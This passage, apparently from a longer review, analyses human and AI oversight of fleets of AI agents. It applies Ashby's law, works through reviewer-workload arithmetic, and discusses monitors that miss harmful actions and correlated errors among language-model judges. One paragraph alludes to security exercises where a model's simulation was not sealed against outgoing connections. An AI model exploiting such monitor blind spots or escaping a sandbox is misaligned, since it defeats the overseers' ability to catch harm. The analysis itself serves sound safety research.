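Averaging these results into one success rate would be a mistake, because people selected the cases in such different ways. The foundation kept games that people could solve. Wang and colleagues' attacking program searched for positions that KataGo handled badly. Anthropic looked for harm, so it would not have counted the times a model responded sensibly to something strange. The records of pilots' emergencies had the same problem.

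The successes and failures are easier to reconcile if we separate two abilities, recognising that a condition is new and forming a response to it. Suppose a controller recognises 60 per cent of the unfamiliar conditions it meets. When it does, it finds an adequate response 95 per cent of the time. When it does not, it carries on as usual, which happens to be adequate 30 per cent of the time. Overall it responds adequately to 69 per cent of unfamiliar conditions:

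0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69

The total rises to 95 per cent if developers make the controller perfect at recognising new conditions, but only to 72 per cent if they instead make it perfect at finding responses.

The best scores on the foundation's games show that some models are now extremely good at finding responses, which is strong evidence against the general claim that only people can do this. The scores provide much less evidence about whether models recognise unfamiliar conditions, because a model starting one of these games already has strong reason to treat it as unfamiliar. KataGo and Claude Mythos 5 both had the information they needed but acted as though nothing unusual was happening. In the power cut, each car could recognise a dark traffic light, but the confirmation system could not adequately take into account that hundreds of other cars were facing one too.

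When a controller fails to recognize a condition, a person can compensate only by noticing what it missed. The person must stay attentive through long periods when nothing seems wrong, which Bainbridge thought was the part of the job that automation makes hardest. Designers can help by providing a source of information that does not pass through the controller. In the security exercises, a simple independent alarm on any outgoing internet connection could have alerted staff that the simulation was not sealed, without anyone having to judge what the model was doing or why.

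## Can people match the variety of the AI systems they oversee?

In the residual-variety argument, a machine is the regulator and has too few responses, so people must supply the rest. When people oversee AI agents, the people are the regulators and the agents' behaviour is a source of disturbances. An agent can combine its tools in an enormous number of ways, but a person can read and judge only a limited number of its actions in an hour. Several papers from 2026 use Ashby's law to argue that this makes some common forms of human oversight inadequate. If they are right, the people whom safety researchers wanted to keep able to act also have too few responses when they oversee agents in these ways.

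### The law turned against the overseer

The boldest argument that people cannot match the variety of AI systems comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for how companies should govern their AI agents. They argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails for mathematical reasons, not because of poor management.

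They support this with two inequalities. The first is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never be larger than H(O). The inequality is therefore true of any agents and any overseer, including a reviewer who approves or rejects each action by tossing a coin. It cannot show that any form of oversight fails.

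The second inequality can fail:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from tools such as automatic alert sorting, summaries and AI supervisors, which, in Beer's terms, amplify and attenuate variety. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to deploy agents only if this condition holds at the busiest times. They also warn that if a company makes new agents very easy to launch, its reviewers will fall behind sooner, because each new agent may interact with all the others.

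A more cautious version comes from Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a report on what the records of AI agents can prove. Janssen argues that an audit at a single point in time is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents if it is their only oversight, because the agents keep producing new behaviour afterwards. Janssen calls this a qualitative application of Ashby's law, not a proof, which seems right. The objection is mostly about timing, so a quarterly audit may be frequent enough if harm builds up slowly and the company can reverse it. An audit can also lead to a lasting change, such as removing a permission that no agent should have had.

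Chin and colleagues consider whole institutions as well as reviewers. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining control of it. For example, AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but a court still needs a lot of time to check it. In an extreme case, they write, AI could add more variety to the world than any human system can handle.

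However, they do not claim that people must match every behaviour. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. One of their own examples shows how an institution can reduce the variety it faces. After AI made it easy to mass-produce survey papers, the preprint server arXiv began to consider computer science surveys only if a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators have fewer papers to judge, though good surveys now take longer to appear there.

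### What an overseer has to tell apart

Under the counting rule, disturbances that need the same response count as one. If an agent writes 10,000 different harmless emails, they count as one because the right response to each is to do nothing. Telukunta and colleagues define H(A) to include only behaviour that needs regulating, but their claim about combinatorial growth concerns behaviour in general. An agent that gains five new tools for reading public web pages can do many more things but may need no more supervision.

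Janssen's report shows that only a few distinctions may matter. Its four examples of yes-or-no findings are whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person was able to intervene, whether a barrier between two parts of an organisation held, and whether an agent's authority was valid when it acted. Four such questions have only 16 possible sets of answers, even if the agents took a million actions.

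Finding the answers can still take a lot of information. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent has permission to read confidential documents about a deal, and another has permission to send messages to a trading desk. The violation, if there is one, is that information passed from the first agent to the second. A reviewer who judges one action at a time would approve both. The overseer may need only a few responses but have to connect many events to choose between them.

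People also have some responses that work in many conditions. They can forbid a whole class of actions in advance, or stop an agent without working out exactly what it is doing. Stopping is a good response only if the stopped state is safe. An agent that drafts reports can stop at any moment, but one stopped halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them split between two systems. Someone also has to notice that the agent needs to be stopped.

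### Five reviewers and 100,000 actions

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and 100 of those 100,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action for six hours can check 180 a day, so five reviewers can check 900. If they choose actions at random, they will see about one of the 100 harmful ones. Checking every action would take 556 reviewers. Telukunta and colleagues are right that unaided oversight fails in a case like this, though it fails because of the workload rather than a mathematical law about human minds.

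Reviewers need to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and that distinction has much less variety than the agents' actions as a whole. If each action is one of 1,000 equally likely kinds, a day's actions have an entropy of about a million bits. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others, the pattern of harmful and harmless actions has an entropy of only about 1,100 bits, which the reviewers have to extract from the million.

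Suppose the company adds an automatic monitor that flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewers receive about 590 alerts a day, which they have time to check. Even if they judge every alert correctly, ten harmful actions get through. Hiring more people to check alerts would not catch those ten, because the monitor never flags them.

This is a problem for the second inequality if a company measures gain by the work it saves. Five reviewers need a gain of 111 to handle 100,000 actions, and the monitor provides 169 by reducing them to 590 alerts. The company therefore satisfies the inequality while missing ten harmful actions a day. A broken monitor that never flagged anything would satisfy it even more easily, so the company also has to measure how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

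Adding agents does not always increase the reviewers' workload as fast as the combinatorial argument suggests. If the company doubles its fleet to 400 agents and the rate of alerts per action stays the same, it will get about 1,180 alerts a day, enough work for seven reviewers. But if the alerts come from interactions between pairs of agents, they will quadruple to about 2,370 a day, because the number of pairs rises from 19,900 to 79,800, and the company will need 14 reviewers. The company can find out which case applies by tracking how alerts increase as it adds agents.

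Restricting the agents may be cheaper than adding reviewers. If 300 of the original 590 alerts concern large payments, the company can stop the agents from making those payments. The reviewers then have 290 alerts, but employees have to make the legitimate large payments themselves.

Daily averages can also hide a shared disturbance like the San Francisco power cut. Telukunta and colleagues imagine an agent that mistakes a harmless login for a stolen account and records this where other agents will read it. Those agents start locking accounts, and the human staff receive thousands of separate, plausible-looking tickets. At two minutes each, 5,000 tickets would occupy five reviewers for more than five days. But because all the tickets have one cause, a person who spotted it might resolve most of them by correcting the original record and unlocking the accounts together.

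### When a second monitor helps

The company could delegate more of the work by adding a second AI monitor to look for the ten harmful actions that the first one misses. This helps only if the two monitors have different gaps. If they miss fractions q₁ and q₂ of the harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

The first monitor misses ten harmful actions in 100. The table shows how many would still get through with different second monitors:

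| Second monitor | Misses on its own (of 100) | Correlation with the first | Missed by both (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the same information | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Equally good, similar mistakes | 10 | 0.56 | 6 |
| Much worse, different mistakes | 34 | 0.07 | 4.4 |
| Equally good, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The much worse monitor adds more than the equally good one that makes similar mistakes. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.07 are realistic for at least one task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested language models as judges of which of two answers is better, and found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies and 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

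A different monitor also adds its own false alarms. If the second monitor is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, the company needs seven reviewers to handle about 1,100 alerts a day instead of 590. A much worse monitor might flag so many harmless actions that nobody could check them all, which would cancel its advantage.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most of the benefit in the table depends on the correlation, so it matters how similar real models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared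 with 13 per cent for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

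This affects people who delegate oversight to AI models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model usually overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options, so researchers should compare any two models' agreement with how likely models in general are to choose each option. This is a good reason not to treat 60 per cent as proof that the models work the same way. It is less reassuring for an overseer, because a harmful action that every monitor classes as harmless gets through regardless of why they agree.

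Researchers often summarise correlated errors as an *effective number* of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

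People disagree about many of the sentences in that test, so some of the "errors" were minority opinions. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective judges, on a task with fixed answers.

The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on the main test, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The researchers warn that this effective number does not predict a majority vote's accuracy. When they added five small open models to a group of six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

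So a group can contain useful differences that a vote fails to use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but that is of little use without a way to recognise the right answer. Even 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

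Careful selection can make a panel of AI models more diverse without making it less accurate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models from a pool of 32. They replaced at most two strong but redundant members with models that ranked 15th or lower, and every panel became both more diverse and slightly more accurate. Voting also helps in some practical work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models gained less than half of what would be expected if the models were independent.

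These studies mostly tested judgments about text and multiple-choice questions. The correlations may differ when models monitor agents at work, so a company would have to measure them for its own monitors.

### Copies of one model and differently trained people

A thousand exact copies of a model that see the same information and always answer alike are equivalent to one judge, because their errors are perfectly correlated. Small changes to the models make little difference. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Adding the second version raised the effective number by 0.11. Kohli reworded the instructions and made the models' answers more random, with almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

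Copies of a model can differ more if they approach the evidence from different positions, as the fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's investigation. But a fresh copy still has whatever gaps its training left, and models from other developers may have the same gaps, as KataGo and other Go programs did.

Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison probably overstates how diverse people are relative to the models. Kohli drew ten answers at random for each question from a pool of 100 people, rather than observing actual panels. The "correct" answer was also the one most of those 100 people gave, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

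These people were not a trained team either. Colleagues with the same training can also share gaps, as most crews did in the nuclear simulator study. Weick recommended divergent perspectives, which should reduce such gaps, but the model studies do not show by how much.

Li and colleagues instead measured how well a panel of models reproduces the full spread of human opinion on a question. By this measure, their panel of 32 models was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people. They estimate that doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.12 of a person. A panel could do badly on this measure and still be good at spotting harmful actions, so the result is more relevant to questions of judgment than of fact.

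Copies of a model can do far more checking than people, which may matter more than diversity when there are many actions to check. In the company with 100,000 actions a day, copies of the monitor can examine every action, but they all miss the same ten harmful ones. Suppose the five reviewers, who have varied backgrounds, would recognise eight of those ten if they saw them. After checking the 590 alerts, they have time for 310 more actions. If they pick these at random from the actions the monitor did not flag, they will find a missed harmful action about once every 40 days, which is far too slow to prevent most of the harm. But if the ten belong to one or two types, a single discovery could show the company what its monitor has been missing.

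People can match the variety of the AI systems they oversee only if they keep their skills, and delegating work to AI may erode those skills. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. Reviewers who rely on an AI monitor to explain every alert might likewise become worse at judging actions on their own.

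Chin and colleagues also worry about what happens when many organisations delegate to the same few models. By one estimate they cite, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a new kind of fraud. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 of them will miss it. If they all rely on the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 will miss it. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but with a shared model there may be no organisation that notices the fraud and can warn the others.

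Chin and colleagues suggest supporting new competitors and placing heavier obligations on the AI companies that society depends on most, as regulators do with large banks. More competitors would help if one company's service went down. They might do much less to keep AI systems from making the same mistakes, since Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone.
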